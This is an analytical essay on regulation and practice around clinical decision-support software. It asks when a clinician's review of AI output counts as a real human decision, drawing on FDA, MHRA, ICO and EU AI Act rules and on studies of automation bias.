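The FDA does not accept that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" can meet Criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the recommendation. It also considers how far the software automates the task. Both points reflect a concern about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The FDA says this bias can lead a clinician to follow incorrect advice, or to fail to act because the software did not prompt them. It expects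 the bias to increase when there is little time to consider other information.

In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the FDA cites only one paper on automation bias, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. Cooley is right that the guidance offers little evidence, although researchers have since tested the effect on clinicians. The objection about urgency is weaker, because the FDA is concerned about doctors who have to act on a machine's advice before they can check it, and experience with urgent decisions does not give them more time to do so.

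A better criticism is that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". In its examples, the FDA counts software as supporting time-critical decisions if it uses daily readings to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need hospital treatment. But software that interprets an inpatient's daily blood results and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can qualify for the exemption. A developer would struggle to work out a time limit from these two examples.

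### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, then replaced the new version on 29 January. Lawyers disagreed about what the first revision changed. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), reported that the FDA had removed its discussion of automation bias and urgency, and concluded that more software would escape regulation. Gonzalez and Newberger said the FDA had moved the discussion from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4, with little practical effect. Covington also thought the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions had not changed.

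In the FDA's text, both factors have moved to Criterion 4. A function must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so a sepsis alarm that once failed Criterion 3 now fails Criterion 4 and is still a device.

The 6 January version still referred to time-critical decisions under Criterion 3. Lawyers from Polsinelli suggested in National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) that this might be an oversight. It apparently was, since the FDA deleted the reference in the 29 January version and described the change as a minor correction. The correction is incomplete, because the examples at the end of the current text still list urgent functions, including the sepsis alarm, as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

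Urgency also limits the concession for single recommendations, because the concession covers only functions that meet the other criteria. It may cover software that recommends one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, but it does not cover software that tells a doctor to give a drug immediately to a patient with suspected stroke, even if that drug is the only appropriate treatment.

### Note-writing tools in Britain

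Under British law, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Regulators judge that intention from the labelling, instructions and promotional material; the law has no equivalent list of four criteria. On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applied this test to note-writing tools in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which covers England, Wales and Scotland.

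The MHRA gives five examples of tools that are not medical devices. They produce transcripts, summaries, structured entries for medication lists or order sets, suggested clinical codes, and draft letters. In each example a clinician reviews the output, and the software adds no clinical suggestion of its own.

Four other examples are devices. One is a scribe with an optional feature that suggests diagnoses or treatments, which remains a device even with a warning that it does not replace ordinary diagnosis. Another recommends diagnoses while showing little or none of its reasoning. A third works out which follow-up tests a patient needs and orders them without a clinician's confirmation. The last has the same functions as the exempt summarising tool, but it is a device because its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

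When it announced the guidance, the MHRA (2026) said that products which place orders without clinician review are devices. Adding a review step does not by itself take a product outside device law. Software that works out which tests a patient needs, lists them and waits for a doctor to click "confirm" would very probably still be a device. A clinician reviews every order, but the software makes a clinical recommendation, which none of the five exempt tools does.

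The opposite case is less certain. A software scribe might order exactly the blood test a doctor asked for aloud, without showing the doctor the order first. The announcement seems to cover this, because the software acts without review. But the only tool in the MHRA's examples that places orders also chooses the tests, so the guidance does not show whether unreviewed clerical action would be enough by itself.

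Britain is stricter than the US about suggested diagnoses. In the US, software that proposes several diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and shows the reasons for them can avoid FDA regulation. In Britain, suggesting diagnoses counts as a medical purpose. If the software gives "decisive information for making a diagnosis", it falls into at least Class IIa, and an independent body must certify it. The MHRA, the British regulator, gives the example of a tool that calculates a disease probability that clinicians can rely on when choosing treatment.

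Doctors have objected to the exemption for scribes. According to *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision not to regulate all automated voice technologies as medical devices*, from the Royal College of Physicians, NHS guidance had previously required suppliers to register as makers of Class I devices, the lowest class, before joining an approved list. The BMJ's *AI scribes* reported complaints that the MHRA was relying on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they had no training to assess.

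The MHRA exempts a summarising tool from device law because its purpose is administrative, but in practice the safeguard is the clinician who checks the summary. An AI scribe could omit a patient's mention of chest pain without the doctor noticing, and device law does not require anyone else to test how often that happens.

### Grading how much the software does

Other bodies grade software by what it contributes to care. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use to bill for their services, and it classifies AI services in *CPT Appendix S*, which it revised in May 2026. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* counts 43 codes accepted under the scheme. There are three categories, and the examples below come from the AMA's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025):

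- **Assistive** software presents relevant data without calculating a score or drawing a conclusion. The AMA's example assesses an electrocardiogram for signs of poor heart function.
- **Augmentative** software calculates a new measure, such as a risk score, that contributes to the patient's care. An example is an estimate of blood flow through a narrowed coronary artery.
- **Autonomous** software interprets the data and reaches a clinical conclusion without a clinician's involvement at that stage. The example is software that interprets images of the retina.

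The first example may need to move. Under the revised definitions, software that reports a numerical risk from an electrocardiogram looks augmentative.

The AMA divides the autonomous category into three levels. For example, insulin-dosing software at Level I would recommend a new dose, which a doctor must accept or reject. At Level II, it would announce the new dose and apply it unless the doctor objects in time. At Level III, it would change the dose immediately and keep adjusting it until a doctor intervenes.

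"Autonomous" in this scheme describes how the software gets from the data to its conclusion. At Level I nothing happens to the patient until a doctor acts, so the software is still decision support. A hospital could bill for an autonomous service and still honestly promise that software never decides patients' care. Level II is harder to reconcile with that promise, because if the doctor is asleep when the warning arrives, the new dose goes ahead without anyone having considered it.

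The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, set out a different scale in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). It grades software by how clinicians use the output:

- Software that **informs** care provides options or background and does not prompt immediate action. It might list the treatments available for a patient's arthritis.
- Software that **drives** care guides the next test or treatment, for instance by identifying which patients a specialist should see first.
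- Software that **diagnoses or treats** produces a result for immediate or near-term action, such as a finding that a stroke came from a bleed and not a clot.

Regulators combine these uses with the seriousness of the patient's condition to place software in one of four risk categories, according to the FDA's summary of the scheme. The categories reflect the harm that a wrong output could cause. Stroke software ranks high even if a neurologist examines every scan, because a mistake could lead to the wrong treatment within minutes. IMDRF (2025) builds on the scheme by linking more features of a product to its risks.

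### When the two legal tests disagree

Software can be regulated as a medical device and still only support decisions. The FDA describes software that uses a patient's record and latest mammogram report to list follow-up options for a clinician to consider. The decision is not urgent, and the software does not select an option. It is a device only because the manufacturer has not disclosed enough about the inputs, the testing or the factors behind its suggestions. If a doctor reads the list, looks at the report and talks to the patient before choosing, the choice counts as a human decision under data protection law.

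An unregulated tool can also end up making the decision. For example, a doctor mentions an MRI scan during a consultation, then rules it out because the patient has an old metal implant. A software scribe misses the second remark and adds the scan to a list of eight orders, which the doctor confirms with one click. British device law does not cover the scribe because its maker intended it only to organise what the doctor said. The doctor had decided against the scan, so the order exists only because of the scribe's mistake.

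The same can happen with a tool that works perfectly. One of the FDA's examples is software that classifies patients with chronic back pain for either conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon. The FDA would not enforce the device rules against it, because the developer intends a clinician to review each recommendation. But if a clinic gave one physiotherapist 90 of these recommendations to approve at the end of a shift, and she approved them unread, the software would have chosen who sees a surgeon. The product's position under the guidance would stay the same, because the developer's intention would not have changed.

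The term "decision support" in a sales brochure may accurately describe a product's regulatory status, but a hospital cannot tell from it who will make the decisions once staff start using the product.

### One deterioration score in four workflows

Suppose software uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to calculate each ward patient's chance of needing intensive care within a day. For a man with heart failure, that chance reaches 78%. Staff usually respond to deterioration with blood tests and intravenous fluids. Fluids help many patients, but they could make this man worse because his heart cannot cope with the extra volume.

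The hospital can use the score in at least four ways. The grades in the table are approximate because neither scale was written for this example.

| What the software does with the score | AMA category | IMDRF category | Does a clinician decide on the fluids? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows it on the chart | Augmentative | Inform | Yes |
| Sends an alert | Augmentative | Drive | Yes |
| Fills in an order for a doctor to sign | Autonomous, Level I | Drive | Only if the doctor considers the case before signing |
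| Places the order | Autonomous, Level II or III | Treat | No, unless someone considers the case in time to stop it |

The software is a medical device in every row. The FDA lists a nearly identical product among its examples of devices, because hourly readings form a pattern and the prediction supports urgent decisions. In Britain, monitoring patients for deterioration counts as a medical purpose. The software is a device in both uses, but a manufacturer that first sold it to display the score might need a new assessment before selling it to place orders.

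When the score appears only on the chart, the doctor finds it among the man's other results. The score indicates that he may be getting worse, and she examines him to find out why. She hears fluid in his lungs and decides not to give him more fluid. But she has to open the chart to see the score, and at two in the morning she may be busy elsewhere.

An alert can determine which patient a nurse sees next, but she still decides what to do at the bedside. Once staff expect the software to warn them, though, they may assume that a patient without an alert is fine. If a patient has a serious infection but a score just below the threshold, a nurse who would once have called the doctor might wait for an alert. Failing to act without a prompt is one of the kinds of error the FDA describes.

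In the third workflow, the alert opens an order with the blood tests and fluids already filled in, so the software now proposes the man's treatment instead of only estimating how ill he is. The doctor can sign with one click, but to know that she should delete the fluids, she has to remember his heart failure or look it up. If she signs from another ward without checking, he receives fluids that she would have withheld after examining him, and the record shows a doctor's order just as it would if she had checked.

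In the fourth case, the software places the order and a nurse connects the drip. A good nurse who knew the patient would probably question the order. But unless the hospital has given her the time and authority to reconsider the treatment, she is carrying out the software's decision.

A hospital that promised never to let AI decide alone would break that promise by using this last workflow. In the UK, it would also need to meet one of the exceptions that allow solely automated decisions using health data, and having the software certified as a medical device is not one of them.

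## When a clinician's review counts as making the decision

When a doctor signs an order that software has prepared, the record shows her name and the time, but it may not show whether she thought about the patient. Her signature records only that she approved the order, whereas the health system has committed to having a person make the decision. The equivalent term in UK law is "meaningful human involvement", and the ICO's draft guidance gives the most detailed account of what that requires.

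### The ICO's criteria

The ICO says that human involvement must be "active and not just a token gesture". According to its draft, the person involved should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
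- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision about a person. The ICO (2026) stopped taking comments on the draft on 29 May.

Influence and authority are separate items because a reviewer can have influence without authority. A nurse who can attach a comment to a rejected referral has some influence over it, because a consultant might read the comment. She has authority only if she can accept the referral herself, or make sure nobody returns it until the consultant has decided.

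The clinician must review the decision before the organisation applies it to the patient. If an automated system changes appointments overnight, a nurse who checks the changes the next morning is too late.

Occasional spot checks don't count as making the decision. If clinicians read one in every 20 of the letters that their clinic's software returns to family doctors, they can reasonably estimate how often the software makes mistakes, but the decisions in the other 19 cases are still automated. Neither does reviewing a case only when someone complains count. The ICO gives the example of a bank that uses software to set credit limits and reviews a case only if the customer challenges the result. The bank's decisions lack meaningful human involvement.

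This rule could cause trouble for hospitals that want to check fewer cases as their software improves. Checking a sample is a normal way to monitor reliable software, and it may be a sensible use of a consultant's time. But a hospital that moves from reading every case to reading a sample has started making automated decisions, and if it has promised patients that it makes none, it needs to change the promise.

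The ICO also says that organisations should record how the human was involved. A name and a time would prove only that someone signed. A short note of what the reviewer looked at and why she agreed would be better evidence, though it would take longer to write. A tick-box reading "I have considered this case" adds little, since a reviewer can tick it as quickly as she can approve the order.

A reviewer can easily fail the last criterion, on relevant data, without noticing. A nurse who reads only a three-line software summary of a referral letter has not considered the data behind the decision, because the data are in the letter. If the summary omits that the patient's headaches wake her at night, the nurse cannot tell from the summary that anything is missing.

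None of the five criteria concerns how often the reviewer disagrees with the software. A doctor who met all five and accepted every recommendation for a month because the software was always right would have the same override rate as a doctor who accepted every recommendation because she had stopped reading them.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include AI in medical devices that need certification by an outside body, and systems that triage emergency patients. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using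 the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, but it does not require a person to review each output. For some systems, a nurse who watches a screen and can press a stop button may be enough. A hospital could therefore comply with Article 14 and still make decisions that count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. If a supplier advertises that its product meets the AI Act's requirements for human oversight, a hospital can infer that its staff will be able to intervene, but not that anyone will have considered a given patient before the software acts.

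### Cigna's claim denials

Health insurance provides a clear example of sign-off without review. In 2023, the American news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors working for the insurer Cigna were rejecting claims in batches and spending only seconds on each. A computer system checked whether the test or treatment on a claim was one that Cigna would pay for with the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the system passed the claim to a company doctor, who could sign the denial without opening the patient's file.

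Cigna disputed the report. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for common, low-cost tests and matched codes without using AI. It also said nobody was denied care, because the check took place after treatment.

The reply is partly persuasive, because refusing to pay for a test that a patient has already had is different from refusing to perform one, although a patient who receives an unexpected bill may well avoid the next test. The point about AI matters less, because a doctor who signs without reading adds nothing to the decision, whether the software is a neural network or a list of codes. Under the ICO's draft, Cigna might argue that the system had made no decision, since people had chosen in advance which codes to match. That argument would not make the doctor's signature any more meaningful, and the reply doesn't show that the doctors considered the individual claims.

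The doctors presumably had the medical training to judge a claim and the power to approve it. A written procedure could accurately have described a qualified physician as making the final decision on every denial, and many hospitals now promise something close to that.

### What reviewers do when the software is wrong

Few people would expect a doctor to catch a mistake in a few seconds. Researchers have also tested clinicians who had more time and knew the software might be wrong.

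*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one such trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, had recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

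Three doctors then scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group given sound advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had good advice, so the gap was probably larger on the three cases where the second group had flawed advice. But the trial did not include doctors working without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice raising the first group's scores. The trial shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice, but it can't show how many of the doctors would have been right without AI.

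Researchers face similar problems when they count cases of automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, counted a response as biased if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, even though some trainees might have made the same mistake unaided.

The small study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this difficulty because its nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a bulge that can burst. The least experienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false mark. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

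An earlier experiment found that experience gave less protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. According to a review article, *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had invented them. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

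| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion, then wrong suggestion | Harmless brain scans rated unremarkable: without AI, then with a false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7%, then 19.8% | 63.3%, then 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3%, then 24.8% | 60.0%, then 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3%, then 45.5% | 63.3%, then 63.3% |

The mammogram figures compare good advice with bad, as in the trial in Pakistan, while the brain scan figures compare bad advice with none. The brain scan study also had only 30 such readings in each group, so it is weak evidence that very experienced readers are immune to bad advice. Still, both studies suggest that a hospital takes a greater risk if it has its most junior staff check AI.

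*Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice, and hospitals would not knowingly buy software that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Results for a more accurate tool look much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists assessed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Accuracy improved after AI assistance more often than it fell. It fell in 32 observations (0.6%), and only 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an incorrect AI answer.

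The rate of harm was low partly because the AI seldom made a mistake. If all 12 harmful cases came from the 120 wrong predictions, as the definition implies, about one wrong prediction in ten led a pathologist into an error. That is far better than the mammogram result, but pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 wrong predictions, because in some of those cases they may have been wrong with or without the AI.

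Evidence from working clinics is also more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors copied a chatbot's assessments into their own reasoning. The researchers compared notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and they did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. It is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if it had mostly suggested what they would have done anyway. The comparison also does not show how doctors responded to the chatbot's mistakes.

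Clinicians often reject AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in other live pilots also adopted few drafts and nearly always needed to edit the ones they sent. These clinicians were not approving everything the software gave them. But a doctor may discard a draft because it is too long or doesn't sound like her, and she can edit a message's tone without checking its medical content.

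*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of the randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question or repeat an examination, which might expose a mistake, but she may have less time to do so because other patients are waiting.

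A review can fail because the reviewer lacks time, information beyond what the software gives her, or the authority to disagree. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

### No time

A hospital can often calculate whether clinicians have enough time to review recommendations. A physiotherapist with 90 recommendations to approve at the end of her shift would need three hours to spend two minutes on each patient. If the clinic has allotted her half an hour, it has decided in advance that she will not review most of them, however conscientious she is.

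*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The study scored each estimate by whether it was above or below 25%. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38.

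The researchers describe this as an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). Those 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate when its advice was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure did not change the rate, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The finding about time pressure is tentative because the researchers had to exclude some data and relied on descriptive statistics for this part.

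The doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case, and bad advice still made their judgments worse, so extra time doesn't guarantee a good review. But none of these experiments tested reviewers who had only a second or two per case, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did. Below some minimum time, a reviewer can't read the case at all, so the review can't meet the ICO's criteria.

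An obvious remedy is to send reviewers fewer outputs. The New York system drafted a reply to every incoming message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave staff more to look through. Producing drafts only on request would remove much of that work. Better instructions to the software raised use of the drafts from 12% to 20%, but staff may use more drafts without checking them more carefully. These studies do not show that reviewers catch more errors when they have fewer outputs to review, although they probably need time to read the outputs to catch errors at all.

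### No independent information

A reviewer who sees just the software's conclusion can only agree with it or guess. To check it, she needs a source the software has not filtered, such as the scan, the original letter or the patient.

Many developers offer an explanation of the output instead. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 randomised study in which clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from deliberately biased AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the biased predictions reduced accuracy to 61.7%. With visual explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, which was still below the baseline and not a statistically significant improvement. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI.

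Explanations can also make a clinician's review worse. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of recent trials, notes that explanations written by language models can influence whether clinicians accept a recommendation. If the model argues fluently for the wrong diagnosis, a busy doctor may stop looking for other possibilities.

This raises doubts about the FDA's Criterion 4, which relies on clinicians being able to review the basis of a recommendation. But the study of visual explanations did not test the fuller disclosure that the FDA recommends. A doctor who is told that the software did not have the patient's kidney results, for example, can look them up.

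A warning tied to the individual case has performed better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the advice, while the other group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case, based on the average of three other language models and shown as a red, amber or green light. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the plausible range ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

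The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The traffic light also fails when the other three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, because the doctor then sees a reassuring signal next to a wrong answer. Using software to flag doubtful answers may be a good way to direct a doctor's limited attention, but if she investigates only the flagged cases, the three models determine which patients she considers.

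Another option is to have clinicians record their own view before they see the AI's. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* did this and still abandoned correct answers in 38 assessments. The study had no group that saw the AI's estimate first, so the procedure may still have prevented some errors. Recording a view first also takes up much of the time that the software was supposed to save.

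Training alone does not solve the problem. The ICO requires training, and a reviewer who doesn't know a tool's limits is poorly placed to question its output. But the doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The study had no comparison group of untrained doctors, so it can't show how much the course helped. According to *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested other safeguards: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His mammography experiment did not test any of these.

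### No authority to disagree

A reviewer can have plenty of time, read the whole record and see that the software is wrong, yet still have little or no power to change the result. In some systems she lacks permission to change it. More often, perhaps, she has permission, but using it brings extra work and scrutiny. Suppose a nurse can approve a discharge recommendation with one click, but to keep the patient in hospital she must write a justification, telephone a manager and explain herself at the weekly bed meeting. The policy allows her to override the software, but the hospital's requirements mean that she will rarely do so.

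The experiments provide almost no evidence about this problem. Their participants could disagree with the AI without consequences, since no manager was counting their overrides and no real patient was waiting for a bed. The experiments measured whether clinicians notice a mistake, but a clinician who notices one at work still has to decide whether to challenge it.

The hospital can give the reviewer the authority that the ICO requires by making it as easy to reject a recommendation as to accept it, letting her decision take effect without a manager's approval, and holding the software's action until she has decided. None of the trials above tested whether these changes lead clinicians to correct more errors.

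Making clinicians accountable could have the opposite effect to the one Dratsch hopes for. A doctor who has to answer equally for every bad outcome has a reason to check the software carefully. But if her hospital investigates only cases where she departed from the software's advice, the safest course for her is to agree. If she then approves a recommendation she doubts and it harms the patient, the decision will carry her name, although the hospital gave her a strong reason to defer to the software.

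## Which decisions count as patient care

Clinician review protects patients only at the steps the provider counts as decisions. Choices made before a doctor diagnoses or treats a patient also affect her care, such as how soon she gets an appointment and how many people look at her scan. If a provider classes these choices as administration, prioritisation or funding, it can leave them to software and still tell patients that people make every decision about their care.

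### Booking an appointment with a family doctor

When patients in England ask their family doctor for help through the NHS App, most requests go to an inbox at the practice. A receptionist or doctor then triages them, deciding how urgent each problem is and who should deal with it. The target is to do this within 24 hours, according to NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*.

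Smart Triage, a product from the British company Rapid Health, does the triage itself. It asks patients about their symptoms, assesses how urgent they are and offers appointments to book immediately. The NHS Innovation Accelerator describes it as working "without manual intervention" from practice staff or clinicians. More than a million patients can now use it through the app.

Staff do see some requests. GP at Hand, a practice based in London, tells patients in *What is Rapid Health Smart Triage and how does it work?* that the system will "usually" let them book directly. The system passes a request to the clinical team if no appointment is available or if the software decides that the request needs further review.

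Suppose a woman describes the early signs of a heart attack as indigestion, and the software offers her a routine appointment. She might book a slot three to seven days away, as patients given a choice typically do. Previously, a doctor reading the inbox might have noticed her age and phoned her. Now no clinician considers her case until the appointment. She can ring the practice if the pain gets worse, but she may not realise that she should.

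Redirecting a patient can be riskier than booking an appointment. If an online urgent care service wrongly sends someone to a pharmacy, there may be no later appointment where a doctor could catch the mistake.

Practices using Smart Triage cut the average wait for an appointment from 11 days to three and took 47% fewer calls at peak hours, according to NHS Innovation Accelerator. These figures don't measure how often the software got a patient's urgency wrong. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS*, which describes an evaluation now under way, says little is known about how services use AI triage or how well it works.

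Rapid Health's *Service definition document* (2026) refers to "clinician-defined urgency rules", but it also says that Rapid Health governs the clinical logic and that buyers do not modify it. A practice might argue that clinicians made the decision when they wrote the rules, but those were not the practice's own clinicians. The ICO's draft exclusion for rules that people set in advance also might not apply, because the software evaluates each patient's answers.

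Another online system, PATCHS, leaves more decisions to staff. Its AI flags requests that look urgent as soon as patients submit them, but the practice still does the triage. A study registered with ISRCTN, a public register of clinical studies, is testing whether the flags are accurate, reduce delays and work fairly for different groups of patients. A practice using PATCHS could more easily keep a promise that AI never decides alone. But if the AI fails to flag an urgent request, staff may not reach it until they have dealt with the flagged ones.

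### Ordering scans and choosing readers

Some hospitals use software to reorder the list of scans waiting for a radiologist. It moves a scan that appears to show bleeding in the brain to the top, and the radiologist still reads every scan. If the software misses a bleed, that patient's scan waits behind less urgent ones. The delay might be an hour in a department that clears its list every day, but in one with a long backlog, a low-ranked scan could wait for weeks because new scans keep going in ahead of it. The radiologist makes the diagnosis, but the delay may already have harmed the patient.

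Sweden's MASAI trial used AI software to choose how many radiologists would read a mammogram. Standard screening there uses two. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with the software, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

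*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results on 31 January. It compared rates of interval cancer, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

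The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, and it succeeded. Headlines that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% overstated the result, because the rates correspond to roughly 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and a gap of 11 could easily be chance.

Other results also favoured the AI group:

- Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.
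- Screening detected a significantly higher share of cancers than the 73.8% in the standard group. The share of healthy women who correctly received an all-clear was the same in both groups, at 98.5%, according to the medical reference service epocrates.
- The AI group had 27% fewer interval cancers of the types other than luminal A, which is usually slow-growing, and 21% fewer large tumours, according to AusDoc.

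ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the researchers' view that the findings could justify using AI in screening programmes, particularly where staff are short. The trial tested the marks and the choice of readers together, though. A hospital that used the score to drop the second reader, but did not show the first reader the marks, could not assume it would get the same results.

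At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so a person still decided whether to call each woman back, but software alone decided whether her mammogram got a second reader. If the AI gave a low score to a mammogram that showed cancer, and the one radiologist who read it also missed the cancer, the woman would receive an all-clear and might not learn of the mistake until she felt a lump.

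A hospital that removes the second reader for some women but not others, because of what software found in their scans, has made a decision about each woman. If it moved every woman to a single reader, it could fairly describe the change as a matter of how it organises its work, and managers could debate and defend that policy.

### When no alert appears

Clinicians usually see a risk tool's output only when a score passes a threshold. Suppose a hospital's software monitors 1,000 patients and raises alerts for 50 of them. Fifteen patients later deteriorate, and ten of those had an alert. Nurses see the 40 false alarms and can override them, but nothing draws their attention to the five patients the software missed. The hospital's override rate covers only the 50 alerts, so it could look excellent even if the software were missing most of the sick patients.

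Whether the missing alert counts as a decision depends on what care those five patients would have had without the software. If nurses still check everyone as often as before, the software hasn't reduced anyone's care. But if the hospital has told nurses to check patients less often when the score is low, the score determines how closely they watch those five, which makes the missing alert a decision.

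Programmes that offer extra help often have no ordinary check that would catch a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), the American health policy organisation KFF describes algorithms that identify people at high risk of hospital admission so that staff can contact them. A person with a low score gets no call and may never learn that the programme exists.

KFF describes a commercial algorithm that assigned Black patients the same risk scores as White patients who were less sick. It used past health care spending to measure need, and the health system had historically spent less on Black patients with comparable conditions. A nurse calling the patients it selected would have had trouble spotting the error, because all of them might have needed help. To find it, someone had to compare the scores with how ill patients were, including those the algorithm had not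 selected.

If a provider promised only to review AI-assisted decisions, it could say that it made no decision about the people it never called. A promise to review every output would cover those people, but the power to override the software does little to help them if nobody has a reason to look at their cases.

### Insulin pumps that adjust the dose

A closed-loop insulin system connects a glucose sensor on the patient's body to an insulin pump. Every few minutes, software reads the sensor, predicts the patient's glucose level and adjusts the dose. At one adjustment every five minutes, that is 288 a day. A doctor or diabetes nurse chooses settings such as the target glucose level with the patient and reviews the results at later appointments. In most systems, the patient still signals to the pump before eating.

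Too much insulin from an automated pump can make a patient lose consciousness, and too little can cause a dangerous build-up of acid in her blood. She can see the readings, hear the alarms, stop the pump, and eat something sugary if her glucose falls. This is closer supervision than most hospital software gets, but it works less well when she is asleep. It can also fail if the sensor is wrong, because the screen and the alarm use the same reading as the pump. She would need to notice symptoms or do a finger-prick test to discover the error.

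A promise to make no automated decisions, taken literally, rules out these pumps. So does a promise that a person will review every output, since no clinic could review 288 adjustments a day for each patient. Yet few patients would feel misled if a hospital made either promise and still prescribed the pumps.

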